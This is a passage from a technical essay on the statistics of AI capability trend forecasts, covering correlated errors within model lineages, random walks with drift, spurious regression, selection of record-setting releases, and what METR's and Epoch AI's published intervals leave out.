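METR's original trend starts in 2019, but Anthropic was founded in 2021, so Anthropic's models appear only in the later part. If they had a constant lead over OpenAI's, some of that lead would show up in the fitted slope as faster progress.

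The offsets must also stay constant. Cameron and Miller point out that when the same people or firms are measured repeatedly, their errors usually become less correlated as the time between measurements grows. If the correlation in Layout B were 0.8 between releases one year apart, 0.64 at two years and 0.51 at three, the design effect would be 0.56 instead of 0.2, and the standard error would be 0.19.

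A single trend can resemble both layouts. A company that releases models for years with a steady lead or lag resembles a lineage in Layout B, while a base model that a company turns into several products within a few weeks resembles one in Layout A. To tell whether the slope is more or less certain than the standard formula suggests, the analyst therefore needs to know whether the deviations belong to the company or to the base model, not just how many releases come from each company.

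### What undoes the gain

The gain in Layout B can disappear if lineages improve at different rates. The slope fitted to all twelve releases is the average of the three lineages' own slopes. Suppose the true slopes vary between lineages with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings a year, so that typical doubling times range from 107 to 140 days. This variation adds 0.4² / 3 to the variance of the average and raises its standard error from 0.12 to 0.26, the value for twelve independent releases. If the standard deviation between lineages is 0.5, the standard error is 0.31. The analyst must also estimate that variation from only three slopes, which leaves two degrees of freedom. With a standard error of 0.31, the interval for the doubling time is then 84 to 220 days.

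The Kloek–Moulton factor misses this because it allows for differences in height but not in slope. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a simulation of about 100,000 units drawn from 100 groups. The explanatory variable was either 0 or 1, and its effect on the outcome was +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half. The within-group correlations of the residuals and of the explanatory variable were both only 0.001, so the factor was almost exactly 1. Yet the standard error was 0.100 when it allowed for the groups and 0.004 when it ignored them.

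A new method that reaches all laboratories also makes the slope less precise under Layout B. Suppose that lineage offsets make up 60% of the variance, and that another 20% is common to all releases from the same half of the period. The six releases of years 0 and 1 then share one deviation, and the six of years 2 and 3 share another. The lineage offsets still cancel, but the difference between the two shared deviations tilts the fitted line. The design effect for the slope is 1.16, slightly worse than the value of 1 for independent releases, even though the lineages contribute three times as much variance as the two halves.

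A precise slope does little to improve forecasts for a new lineage, because the analyst knows how far each existing lineage lies from the trend but not how far a new one will lie. In Layout B, these offsets have a standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.89 doublings, which equals 109 days of progress.

A forecast for year 4, one year after the last releases, has a typical error of 0.58 doublings (a factor of 1.5 in the time horizon) for the next model of an existing lineage and 1.17 doublings (a factor of 2.2) for the first model of a new lineage. If all twelve releases were independent, the typical error would be 1.22 doublings, so halving the standard error of the slope improves the forecast for a new lineage by only about 5%.

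| | Independent releases | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design effect of the slope | 1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Effective sample size for the slope | 12 | 4.6 | 60 |
| Standard error of the slope (doublings a year) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Effective sample size for the height | 12 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Typical error for a new lineage in year 4 (doublings) | 1.22 | 1.52 | 1.17 |

The forecast errors in the table apply only if all lineages improve at the same rate and the analyst knows the slope, the scatter and the correlation well enough to choose the right formula. With three or four lineages, any estimate of the correlation is little more than a guess.

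### When the list of releases is complete

One possible objection is that none of this applies to the frontier, because Epoch AI's list of record-setting releases includes every model that has set a record on the index since GPT-4. That makes the list closer to a census than to a poll, which needs a margin of error because it covers perhaps a thousand people out of millions. If no releases are missing, there seems to be no sampling error, and the correlation between releases seems irrelevant.

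The objection is largely right for questions about the past. If the question is how fast the record rose between two dates, an analyst can fit a line to all the records in that period and report its slope. Because the fit includes every record, the slope has no error from drawing an unusual set of releases, though it can still be wrong because the scores are estimates based on a limited set of benchmark questions or tasks.

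Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) give this view a theoretical basis in the final version of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They distinguish between describing the population at hand and describing the process that generated it. For the population at hand, the standard error depends only on how researchers sampled the units and how the units came to receive the treatment. Similarity within groups does not by itself justify a wider interval. They also argue that allowing for groups can make an interval far too wide, contrary to the common view that it does no harm.

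Abadie and colleagues' main example uses records of 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census to estimate how much more people earn if they have been to college. Treating people as independent gives a standard error of 0.0012, and the usual adjustment for similarity within states gives 0.0269. But the usual adjustment allows for states that are missing from the data, and here every state is present. Their method takes this into account and gives 0.0035. Their formulas are for the effect of a treatment, such as going to college, so they can't be applied directly to a trend over time, but the distinction between the two kinds of question does carry over.

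Epoch AI's list, however complete, does not include future releases. To predict them from past releases, a forecaster has to assume that the same process produces both, and that the observed history is one of many it could have produced. For example, OpenAI might have released its first reasoning model half a year later, or one of Anthropic's large training runs might have failed. The same process would then have produced a different fitted slope. The standard error describes how much the slope would vary between such histories.

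Each of those histories would have its own lineages, with their own offsets and rates of improvement, so the similarity within lineages matters again. In the 2017 version of their paper, Abadie and colleagues explain that when the groups in the data are a sample, the reason to adjust for them is that the population contains groups that are not in the data. For a forecaster, these missing groups include the lineages that laboratories have yet to start.

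The 2022 version expresses this with a number q, the share of all relevant groups that is in the data. The correct variance is

V(q) = q·V(1) + (1 − q)·V(cluster)

V(1) is the variance when every group is in the data, and V(cluster) is the variance with the usual adjustment for groups. If the goal is to describe the frontier's past, the data include all the lineages of interest, so q is 1. A forecaster estimating the rate of a process that will keep producing new lineages has seen only a few of them, so q is close to 0 and the full adjustment is appropriate.

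An analyst can't determine q from the data. In the simulation with 100 groups, the standard error of 0.004 is correct if those groups are the whole population, and 0.100 is correct if they were drawn at random from 1,000, but the analyst would see the same numbers in both cases. In 10,000 repetitions of the first case, 95% intervals that ignored the groups contained the true value 95% of the time, and intervals that allowed for them always did, because they were much too wide.

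The same is true of Layout A. If the scores are exact, a historian can report a rise of 3 doublings a year with no margin of error. A forecaster who uses the same twelve releases has to report 3 plus or minus 1.8. Even that margin covers only differences between lineages. The spread of reasoning models after September 2024 affected nearly every laboratory, and it is the only example in the list of releases from which to judge how often such changes come and how large they are.

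## When deviations from the trend persist over time

Suppose a release has twice the time horizon expected for its date. If the test's tasks happened to suit that model, the next release should be back near the trend line. If the laboratory found a better training method, later releases will probably use it too, and the series will stay higher than it would otherwise have been. A regression line treats every deviation as temporary, while a *random walk with drift* treats every deviation as lasting because each release builds on the one before.

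Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the two accounts as

yₜ = a + b·t + eₜ (fixed line)

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ (random walk with drift)

where y is the logarithm of the quantity that grows. In the second equation μ is the *drift*, the average step per period, and nₜ is an independent shock. Adding up all the steps since the start gives

yₜ = y₀ + μ·t + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ

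On average, both series rise along a straight line. A score in the fixed-line series deviates from that line only by its own error, but a score in the random walk deviates by the sum of all shocks so far.

The two accounts' forecasts also start from different points. In the earlier example with four METR releases, the fitted line reaches about 10 hours one year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. A random walk continues from the last release, Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and reaches 9.4 hours on the same day. The forecasts nearly agree because Claude Opus 4.5 lies close to the line, but their error margins differ greatly.

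There are reasons to expect both temporary and lasting deviations in AI. Measurement error is temporary because a lucky result for one model doesn't affect the next one's. Reasoning training stayed in use after 2024, so its effect could carry over to later models. A real gain fades relative to the trend line only if progress slows afterwards. This could happen if computing power grows steadily and a good training run only brings forward an improvement that more computing power would have produced a few months later.

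### Deviations that fade gradually

An intermediate case is *first-order autocorrelation*, in which a fraction φ of each deviation survives to the next release:

eₜ = φ·eₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here vₜ is a new independent error. If φ is 0, the deviations are independent, and if φ is 1, they follow a random walk. In between, two deviations that are k releases apart have a correlation of φᵏ. Summing these correlations multiplies the variance of an average by about 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). For an average of n evenly spaced points, therefore,

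effective sample size = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

With φ = 0.5, the formula makes twelve releases worth four independent ones for estimating an average. The formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact value for twelve releases is 4.5. For the slope of a line fitted to the same releases, the exact value is 5.8. The variance formulas in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* (Canjels and Watson, 1994) imply that in a long series, correlation inflates the variance of the slope and the average by the same factor.

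Real releases are not evenly spaced, so it makes more sense to measure how much of a deviation remains after a given length of time. Suppose half remains after six months, which means 89% remains after one month. Six years of releases at six-month intervals give 12 points and, by the formula, an effective sample size of 4.0. Monthly releases over the same six years give 72 points but an effective sample size of only 4.2. Granger and Newbold (1974) similarly observe in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that one more term in a smooth economic series of 20 terms adds very little information because it so closely resembles the previous one.

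At φ = 1 the formula gives zero. The variance of the deviations then grows over time, and the precision of the slope requires a separate calculation.

### Why elapsed time limits what is known about the drift

Take a random walk that lasts T years, with shocks of variance σ² a year. The obvious estimate of the drift is the average yearly step:

μ̂ = [(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_T − y_T₋₁)] / T = (y_T − y₀) / T

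Every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. As Farmer and Lafond note, the estimate needs only two points, the first and the last. Its error is the sum of T independent shocks divided by T, and the variance is therefore

Var(μ̂) = Tσ² / T² = σ² / T

The number of releases does not appear in this formula. Even a more sophisticated estimate could not gain precision from the releases in between, because once the start and end of the series are known, any given path between them is as likely under fast drift as under slow drift.

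Investors face the same limit when they estimate the average return on shares. Jacquier (2013) explains that more frequent observations improve the estimate of σ, but only a longer calendar span makes the estimate of the average more precise. Economists usually credit this rule to a 1980 paper by Robert Merton.

The releases in between also help average out measurement noise. If each score has an independent measurement error with variance ω², estimating the drift from only the first and last scores adds 2ω²/T² to the variance of the estimate. METR's intervals for single models suggest measurement errors of roughly half a doubling. With three years of data and yearly shocks of one doubling, these errors raise the standard error of the drift from 0.58 to 0.62 doublings a year, and extra releases can remove at most that increase.

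Analysts normally fit a least-squares line through all the releases instead of joining the first to the last. With many releases, the slope of this line has a true variance of

6σ² / (5T)

which is 20% more than the minimum. Canjels and Watson express this by saying that least squares is 5/6 as efficient as the average of the steps. The estimate itself is therefore quite good. The trouble is its standard error, because the usual formula assumes independent deviations and divides by a sum that grows with every release. The table gives the results for three years of evenly spaced releases with yearly shocks of one doubling and no measurement noise. All values are in doublings a year.

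| Releases | True standard error, first and last release only | True standard error, least squares | Typical standard error from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

Increasing the number of releases from six to 60 cuts the calculated standard error by more than two-thirds, but the true standard error rises slightly. Halving the value of 0.58 would require 12 years of data instead of three.

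If 12 releases give an estimated drift of 3 doublings a year, or one every 122 days, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 109 to 137 days for the doubling time. Allowing for the random walk widens the interval to 85 to 213 days. The narrower interval would miss the true doubling time more than half the time.

The four METR releases span 273 days, and joining the first to the last gives a doubling time of 113 days. The steps between them imply yearly shocks of about 1.2 doublings, although some of that must be measurement noise. The standard error of the drift is then 0.0038 doublings a day, compared with 0.0016 from the regression. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from a negative drift to a doubling every 40 days. If deviations persist, these nine months of data alone cannot rule out that horizons have no tendency to grow.

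METR's original doubling time of 207 days corresponds to 1.76 doublings a year. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of one doubling, the least-squares slope over six years of data has a standard error of 0.45 doublings a year. The interval for the doubling time then runs from about 140 to 410 days, much wider than METR's own 166 to 240.

### How forecast errors build up

A forecast for τ years after the last release has two sources of error. Future shocks contribute σ²τ to the variance. The error in the drift grows in proportion to the distance of the forecast and contributes σ²τ²/T. The total is

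σ²(τ + τ²/T)

With three years of data and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of one doubling, a forecast two years ahead has a variance of 2 + 4/3 = 3.3. The standard deviation is 1.8 doublings, or a factor of 3.5 in either direction, and a 95% prediction interval spans a factor of about 12 in either direction. Knowing the drift exactly would only reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.7. An analyst who fits a fixed line to 12 releases from this random walk will typically calculate a standard deviation of 0.75 doublings, or a factor of 1.7.

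Published AI forecasts usually start from a fixed linear trend. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier models had improved by 0.55 units a year on their original capability scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the trend by three years and projected a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. The slope's interval implies a gain of between 1.35 and 2.01 units. Persistent shocks during those three years would widen that range further. Ho and colleagues warn that the trend could slow down or accelerate, but the interval doesn't account for this.

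Resampling the releases doesn't account for deviations that persist over time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's horizons and resamples the models 10,000 times to obtain ranges for future dates. It states that these ranges reflect variation across the selected models and that the dates hold only if the trend continues. Every resample draws on releases from the same few years, so none includes the shocks of the next few years. If a new method raised the horizon of every release after a certain date, nearly all the resamples would include that increase.

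### Spurious regression

Economists learned about this problem from regressions that found relationships between unrelated series. Granger and Newbold simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about five of the 100 pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters of them. The usual formula understated the standard error by a factor of 5.6, so an estimate would have had to be about 11 calculated standard errors from zero, instead of two, to count as significant.

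Adding more unrelated random walks as explanatory variables made the results look even better. With five, the test indicated a relationship in 96% of the simulations, and the regression explained 59% of the variance on average. Replacing each series with its step-to-step changes reduced the rate of false findings to between 2% and 10%.

Granger and Newbold also cite a regression on 16 years of British data, from 1947 to 1962, which is about as short as an AI trend. Regressing consumption on the money stock and on spending that does not depend on income gave an adjusted R² of 0.99. (Adjusted R² is the share of variance a regression explains, corrected for the number of explanatory variables.) The same regression on yearly changes gave an adjusted R² of −0.03.

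In a capability trend, the explanatory variable is the date. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied regression on time using random walks with no drift. A straight line still explained about 44% of the variance, regardless of the series' length, and conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. The residuals varied only about 14% as much as the original series, so the fit made the data look much less erratic than they were.

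AI capabilities have certainly risen, but a close fit to a trend line is not evidence that the line is fixed. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR reports an R² of 0.98 for a line through 15 frontier models and interprets it as strong evidence of exponential growth. But a line fitted to six years of a random walk that doubles every 207 days on average would typically have an R² of about 0.96 with yearly shocks of one doubling, and 0.98 with shocks of 0.7 doublings. A high R² shows that the drift has been large relative to the shocks, which is true whether capabilities follow a fixed line or a random walk with drift.

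The residuals can also mislead. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that a random walk seems to move in cycles once an analyst subtracts a fitted line. The typical cycle lasts 83% of the length of the sample, so six years of AI releases would show one slow wave lasting about five years. A random walk with constant drift often leaves the pattern seen in the four METR releases, with the middle two above the line and the outer two below it, which makes it harder to choose between a straight and a curved trend.

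### Forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on the costs of other technologies. They collected yearly data on 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then used *hindcasting*, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. Each forecast used six years of data, which give five yearly changes. Repeating this for every possible starting year and number of years ahead produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than 20 years ahead.

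As the formula predicts, the squared errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes behind each forecast. They were also about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock recur in the following year's change:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θ·vₜ₋₁

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the actual errors three to 20 years ahead. One and two years ahead, they were somewhat too small but still within the margin of error. This value of θ implies that a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. In the three-year example, it would raise the standard deviation of the two-year forecast from 1.8 doublings to 2.1 (a factor of 2^2.1, or 4.3).

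The agreement is partly by construction, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match these same errors. Averaging separate estimates for the individual technologies gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected because it implied errors that were too small. The way the errors grow with distance is stronger evidence for the random walk, since one value of θ had to fit all 20 distances. Farmer and Lafond also report that the random walk forecasts better on average than a regression on time, especially over short distances.

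The technologies were chosen with hindsight. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which costs would keep falling, and the 13 excluded products include crude oil and nuclear electricity. So the errors may be smaller than a forecaster should expect for a new technology. Even among the 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years.

Replacing time with another explanatory variable does not remove the shocks. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts based on Wright's law and forecasts based on time usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

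The 53 technologies also give a rough outside estimate of σ, which is hard to measure from a few AI releases. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, a relationship Farmer and Lafond fitted in two ways. At METR's original rate of one doubling every 207 days, the two fits imply yearly shocks of 1.4 and 0.8 doublings. Both values are extrapolations, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved more slowly than METR's rate, and a time horizon is a different kind of quantity from a cost. Still, a yearly shock of one doubling is not an extreme assumption.

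### Why a dozen releases cannot settle the matter

If deviations from the trend persist, neighbouring residuals should be similar, but fitting a line to a short series hides much of that similarity. For 12 evenly spaced releases with independent deviations, the correlation between neighbouring residuals averages about −0.17. If the deviations instead follow a random walk, it averages only about 0.3, because the slope of the fitted line shifts to follow the walk and absorbs most of its movement. In both cases the correlation varies by roughly 0.25 from one set of 12 releases to another, so an observed value of 0.1 would be unremarkable whether the deviations were independent or followed a random walk.

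Measurement noise makes the two even more alike, because it adds independent errors to the random walk. Keeping only record-setting releases creates further dependence between the data points, because each one must beat the last.

The accounts differ most over long periods. In a random walk, the variance of the change between two releases grows in proportion to the time between them, whereas with a fixed line it is the same whether they are one month or three years apart. Checking this requires many long periods that don't overlap, but three years of data contain only three such periods of one year, or one of three years.

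Longer economic series have the same problem. Rudebusch (1990), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, found that fixed-trend and random-walk models of many series imply that deviations last for very different lengths of time, yet the standard tests for a random walk cannot distinguish the models. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for such tests, as they often had only 15 or 20 points. They could test the random walk only by pooling the forecast errors of 53 technologies. AI has no comparable pool, because METR's horizons and the ECI cover many of the same models.

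Least squares is a safer way to estimate the slope than using only the first and last releases, because it works reasonably well under both accounts. If the series is a random walk, the least-squares standard error is at most 10% larger than the best possible one. If deviations are independent, the standard error from using only the first and last releases is about 1.5 times the least-squares one when there are 12 releases, and 3.2 times when there are 60.

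The analyst has to judge whether deviations from the trend persist, because the standard error depends on it. In the example with 12 releases over three years, the standard error is about 0.15 doublings a year if the deviations fade and 0.61 if they persist. Canjels and Watson developed confidence intervals that allow for not knowing φ and applied them to the post-war growth of income per person in 128 countries. For most countries the intervals were wide, even with decades of data.

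## What changes when only record-setting releases are fitted

Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 cover 230 releases. Only 18 of them, counting one model per date, set a record from GPT-4 onwards. METR and Epoch AI have usually fitted their trends to record-setters alone, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). This makes sense for estimating what the best available model can do, since many of the other 212 are small or cheap models not built to set records. But it selects releases for the regression by their scores, which makes the points dependent even if the releases were independent.

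Suppose that two releases have the same true capability and that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The second release sets a record only if its error is larger than the first one's. Among pairs where it does, the errors have a correlation of 0.47, even though they are uncorrelated across all pairs. In these record-setting pairs, the first score is on average 0.56σ too low and the second 0.56σ too high. Because each record is higher than the last, a line fitted to records always rises, even when capability hasn't improved.

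Real progress weakens this effect, because a release that is better by several σ will nearly always set a record. But on the ECI, each record date since GPT-4 has raised the record by only about 2 points on average, and the 90% interval for a single score usually extends at least 2 points either side. Luck therefore still affects which releases count as records.

### Missing spells and lucky scores

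GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024. Epoch AI lists 54 releases from the months in between, including a version of GPT-4 Turbo that missed the record by 0.2 points. A fit to record-setters leaves out all 54 and represents that period with only two data points, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released 23 days apart at the end of 2025, also add two data points to the fit.

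When only records are fitted, a period without new records at the end of the data does not affect the trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models ends with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026. None of the next 20 releases beat it, and by 1 September the extended line was 2.7 points above the record, but those 12 weeks had no effect on the slope. GPT-6 Astra has since set a new record, so this was not the start of a long slowdown, but the fit on 1 September would have looked the same if it had been.

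A lucky early score does more damage, because it also removes later releases from the data. GPT-4 has a score of 126.2 with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. It is the first of the ten releases behind Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which rises by 6.4 points a year. Moving GPT-4 to the top of its interval and leaving the other nine in place would lower the slope to 4.7. But the next four releases, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would then no longer be records. Without them the slope falls to 3.2, half the original value. (This holds the other scores fixed, whereas some of them would move too in Epoch AI's joint estimate.)

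### More releases, a higher frontier

The best of many releases tends to be further above the average than the best of a few. With two releases, the better score equals their average plus half the distance between them. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of σ√2 and an average size of 2σ/√π. The better score is therefore above the two releases' average by a mean of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. For more than two releases, this mean generally has to be computed numerically.

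These figures are smaller when the errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the part they share raises or lowers every release equally, so which release is best depends only on the individual parts, which have standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, the best release's advantage is √0.2, or about 0.45, times what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Releases in the year | Expected best, independent errors | Expected best, correlation 0.8 |
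|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.25σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.52σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.69σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 1.01σ |

Suppose that laboratories release two models one year and ten the next, with no underlying progress, and that the models' time horizons vary with a standard deviation of one doubling. If the models vary independently, the best horizon in the second year will be almost one doubling higher on average. If their horizons have a correlation of 0.8, the apparent gain falls to 0.44 doublings, because ten closely related models give a laboratory fewer chances of an outstanding result than ten separate attempts.

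A steady pace of releases raises the frontier without changing its slope. The slope is too steep only while the pace is increasing, and each further increase has a smaller effect. For example, going from ten releases a year to 50 raises the frontier less than going from two to ten.

Whether the extra height is an illusion depends on where the scatter comes from. The best of ten models may lead because its training run went unusually well, in which case it really is better, or because it happened to suit the test, in which case its lead is false. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses the second case, in which someone scores several candidates on the same data and reports the winner's result. The first quarter of the data contributes about half of the total bias in the winner's summed score, so that bias grows in proportion to the square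 root of the number of test items. A test four times as long would therefore halve the bias in the average score, but it would not reduce differences between training runs.

The number of releases on Epoch AI's list has grown only moderately. The list has 50 from 2023, 62 from 2024, 60 from 2025 and 58 from the first eight months of 2026, a yearly rate of 87. Few of these were contenders for the record. If the number of contenders rose from 10 to 15 a year and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected best score would rise by 0.6 points. That one-time gain is small compared with the frontier's recent rise of 14 points a year.

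### Four ways to prepare the same data

Epoch AI's April 2026 report examined whether progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's horizons and two indices of its own. Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways to check that the result did not depend on the selection of releases.

The first, *SOTA on release* (SOTA means state of the art), is the usual series of record-setters. The second, *named releases*, takes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. It selects releases by name rather than score, so disappointing models stay in. Claude Opus 4, for example, would be included even though it came out in May 2025 four points below the ECI record, which excludes it from any series of records. The drawbacks are that the analyst must decide what counts as a minor variant and that all the points come from three companies.

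The third way, *daily max*, gives every day the best score achieved so far, so a year without a record counts as a year of flat values instead of dropping out of the fit. But the resulting staircase overstates progress when records become more frequent. If laboratories improve their models steadily by 14 points a year and release a record-setter once a year, the staircase is on average 7 points below what they have achieved internally. With a record every seven weeks, it is only about 1 point below. Moving from yearly records to one every seven weeks would add about 6 points to the measured trend, even if progress did not speed up.

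The fourth way, using *daily interpolated* values, avoids this by joining successive records with straight lines. It assumes steady improvement between records, and it cannot cover the time since the latest record because the next one is not yet known.

The table applies three of these methods to the reasoning models in the September 2026 scores. The last column is the standard error from the usual formula, which treats every point as independent.

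| Data | Points | Slope (ECI points a year) | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters on release | 13 | 14.2 | 0.63 |
| Daily maximum, to 1 September 2026 | 720 | 14.5 | 0.08 |
| Daily interpolation, to the last record | 636 | 13.9 | 0.07 |

The slopes are close together, so the choice hardly matters for this trend. But the standard errors of the daily series are far too small, because the hundreds of daily values all come from the same 13 scores and each day's deviation from the line is almost identical to the previous day's. Using hourly values would shrink the standard errors further without adding any information.

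To check how stable its results were, Epoch AI left out one release at a time from series with one point per release. For daily series, it left out blocks of consecutive days amounting to 10% of the data rather than treating each day as separate evidence, since dropping a single day would change almost nothing. It also scored forecasts from the first two series in two ways, once averaging the errors over releases and once over days, so that busy periods would not dominate.

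The broad conclusions were the same with all four ways of preparing the data, which is good evidence that they don't result from the gaps between records or the timing of releases. However, three of the four series use exactly the same record-setters and the fourth shares many of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be.

### When the choice decides the result

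The slopes can also differ greatly. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, studied how quickly algorithms that learn by trial and error came to need less practice. He recorded how many frames of play each newer algorithm needed to match an older algorithm's score on 57 Atari video games. Halving the number of frames counts as doubling the efficiency.

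Dorner fitted the trend in three ways. The *jumps only* version used just the results that set a record. The *all results* version included a point for every publication but gave it the record value at that date, so a paper that didn't improve on the record counted as evidence of stagnation. The continuous version used the record value at every moment up to a chosen end date, much like Epoch AI's daily maximum.

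| Score to match | All results | Jumps only | Continuous to November 2019 | Continuous to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 10.8 months | 8.2 months | 10.4 months | 12.2 months |
| C51 (2017) | 17.8 months | 1.2 months | 25.6 months | 42.6 months |

The fits give similar doubling times for matching the score of DQN, an early and fairly weak algorithm, but for the stronger C51 the doubling times range from five weeks to three and a half years. The record for matching C51 changed only once in three years, soon after the first result, so the fit to jumps included one quick improvement and none of the stagnation that followed. The continuous fit included the stagnation but depended heavily on the end date. Nine more months without a record lengthened its doubling time by 17 months.

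Dorner suspected that a noisy outlier might have set the C51 record too high for others to beat. He used all results for his main estimates because single outliers affect them less and long periods without a new record still count, although the slope then also depends on the dates of papers that set no record. In 19 of his 26 combinations of task and score, fitting only the records gave a shorter doubling time than fitting all results, and in five it gave a longer one. Most differences were small, and the large ones occurred where there were few records, all of them early.

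### How many records chance would produce

If every release were drawn at random from the same distribution, records would soon become rare. The tenth release would have a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance. Over 230 releases, these chances add up to about six expected records, whatever the shape of the distribution. On Epoch AI's list, the record rose on 18 dates.

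The waiting times between records also differ from those expected under constant random sampling. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) prove that such sampling makes the gaps grow by a factor of about 2.7 from one record to the next. They did not find this growth in machine learning benchmarks or in speedruns, where players try to finish a computer game as fast as possible. On the ECI, the longest gap came first, after GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for even a third as long. Lucky draws at a constant rate therefore cannot explain the rise of the frontier, though they can distort the fitted slope.

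Random sampling could still fit the records if the number of attempts grew exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla reject this account because it could reproduce any series of records if the distribution and sampling rate can be chosen freely, so it explains very little.

Instead they modelled the size of each improvement directly. Their data contain 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021, and no benchmark has more than 13. With so few points per series, separate fits would be hopeless, so they used a *random-effects model*, which gives each benchmark its own level but assumes that all the levels come from one common distribution. A benchmark with three records thus borrows information from the others. For the improvement after record number t on benchmark c, the model is

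log(improvement) = α_c + β·log(t) + ε

where α_c is the benchmark's own level, β is common to all benchmarks and ε is an independent error. The improvement is the fall in the log-odds of the error rate, that is, in the logarithm of errors divided by correct answers. The estimate of β was −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first.

Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the rest. The mean absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because they held back only improvements. The test also covered only the size of the next record, and a capability forecast needs its date too.

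The scatter around the model is more useful for judging a short series of records. A 95% range for the next improvement runs from about one-seventh of the typical size to seven times that size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement ten times larger than recent ones happens roughly once in 50 records, so a series of 13 or 18 records would probably not contain one.

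## What METR's published intervals cover and leave out

METR originally estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval shows how much the estimate would vary if METR tested the same 12 models on different sets of similar tasks. It does not account for the choice of models, persistent deviations from the trend, or systematic errors in the human completion times.

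Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. METR's data have three levels. Related tasks form families, each family contains one or more tasks, and each model attempts each task about eight times. One round of the bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite. Some families will appear more than once and others not at all.
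2. Draw tasks from each of these families in the same way.
3. Draw attempts at each of these tasks in the same way.
4. Fit a new success curve to each model and a new trend line to the resulting horizons.

The published interval is the middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 rounds.

The bootstrap draws task families first because a model that can create a 3×3 crossword can probably create a 5×5 one too, so the two tasks are not independent evidence. Releases from one lineage are not independent evidence either, but the bootstrap does not resample the models, and each of the 12 appears exactly once, on its own date, in every round.

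The standard regression formula, by contrast, uses only the scatter of the releases around the line. With 12 releases and an R² of 0.96, the lowest value Kwa and colleagues give, it produces an interval of 181 to 242 days. This is similar in width to the bootstrap interval, but for different reasons. If one company's training run had gone badly and its model had fallen far below the line, the regression interval would be wider, but the bootstrap interval would barely change.

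### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

The interval for a single model's horizon is wide, often a factor of two in each direction. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon and so shifts the trend line without tilting it.

How much this helps depends on how far the models share their errors. The success rates of two models across tasks have an average correlation of about 0.73, but much of that arises because every model does better on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues also compared each success rate with the rate expected from the task's length and the model's horizon, and the correlation between these differences is only 0.38. If the errors of every pair of horizons had that correlation, the standard error of the slope would be about 21% smaller than with independent errors.

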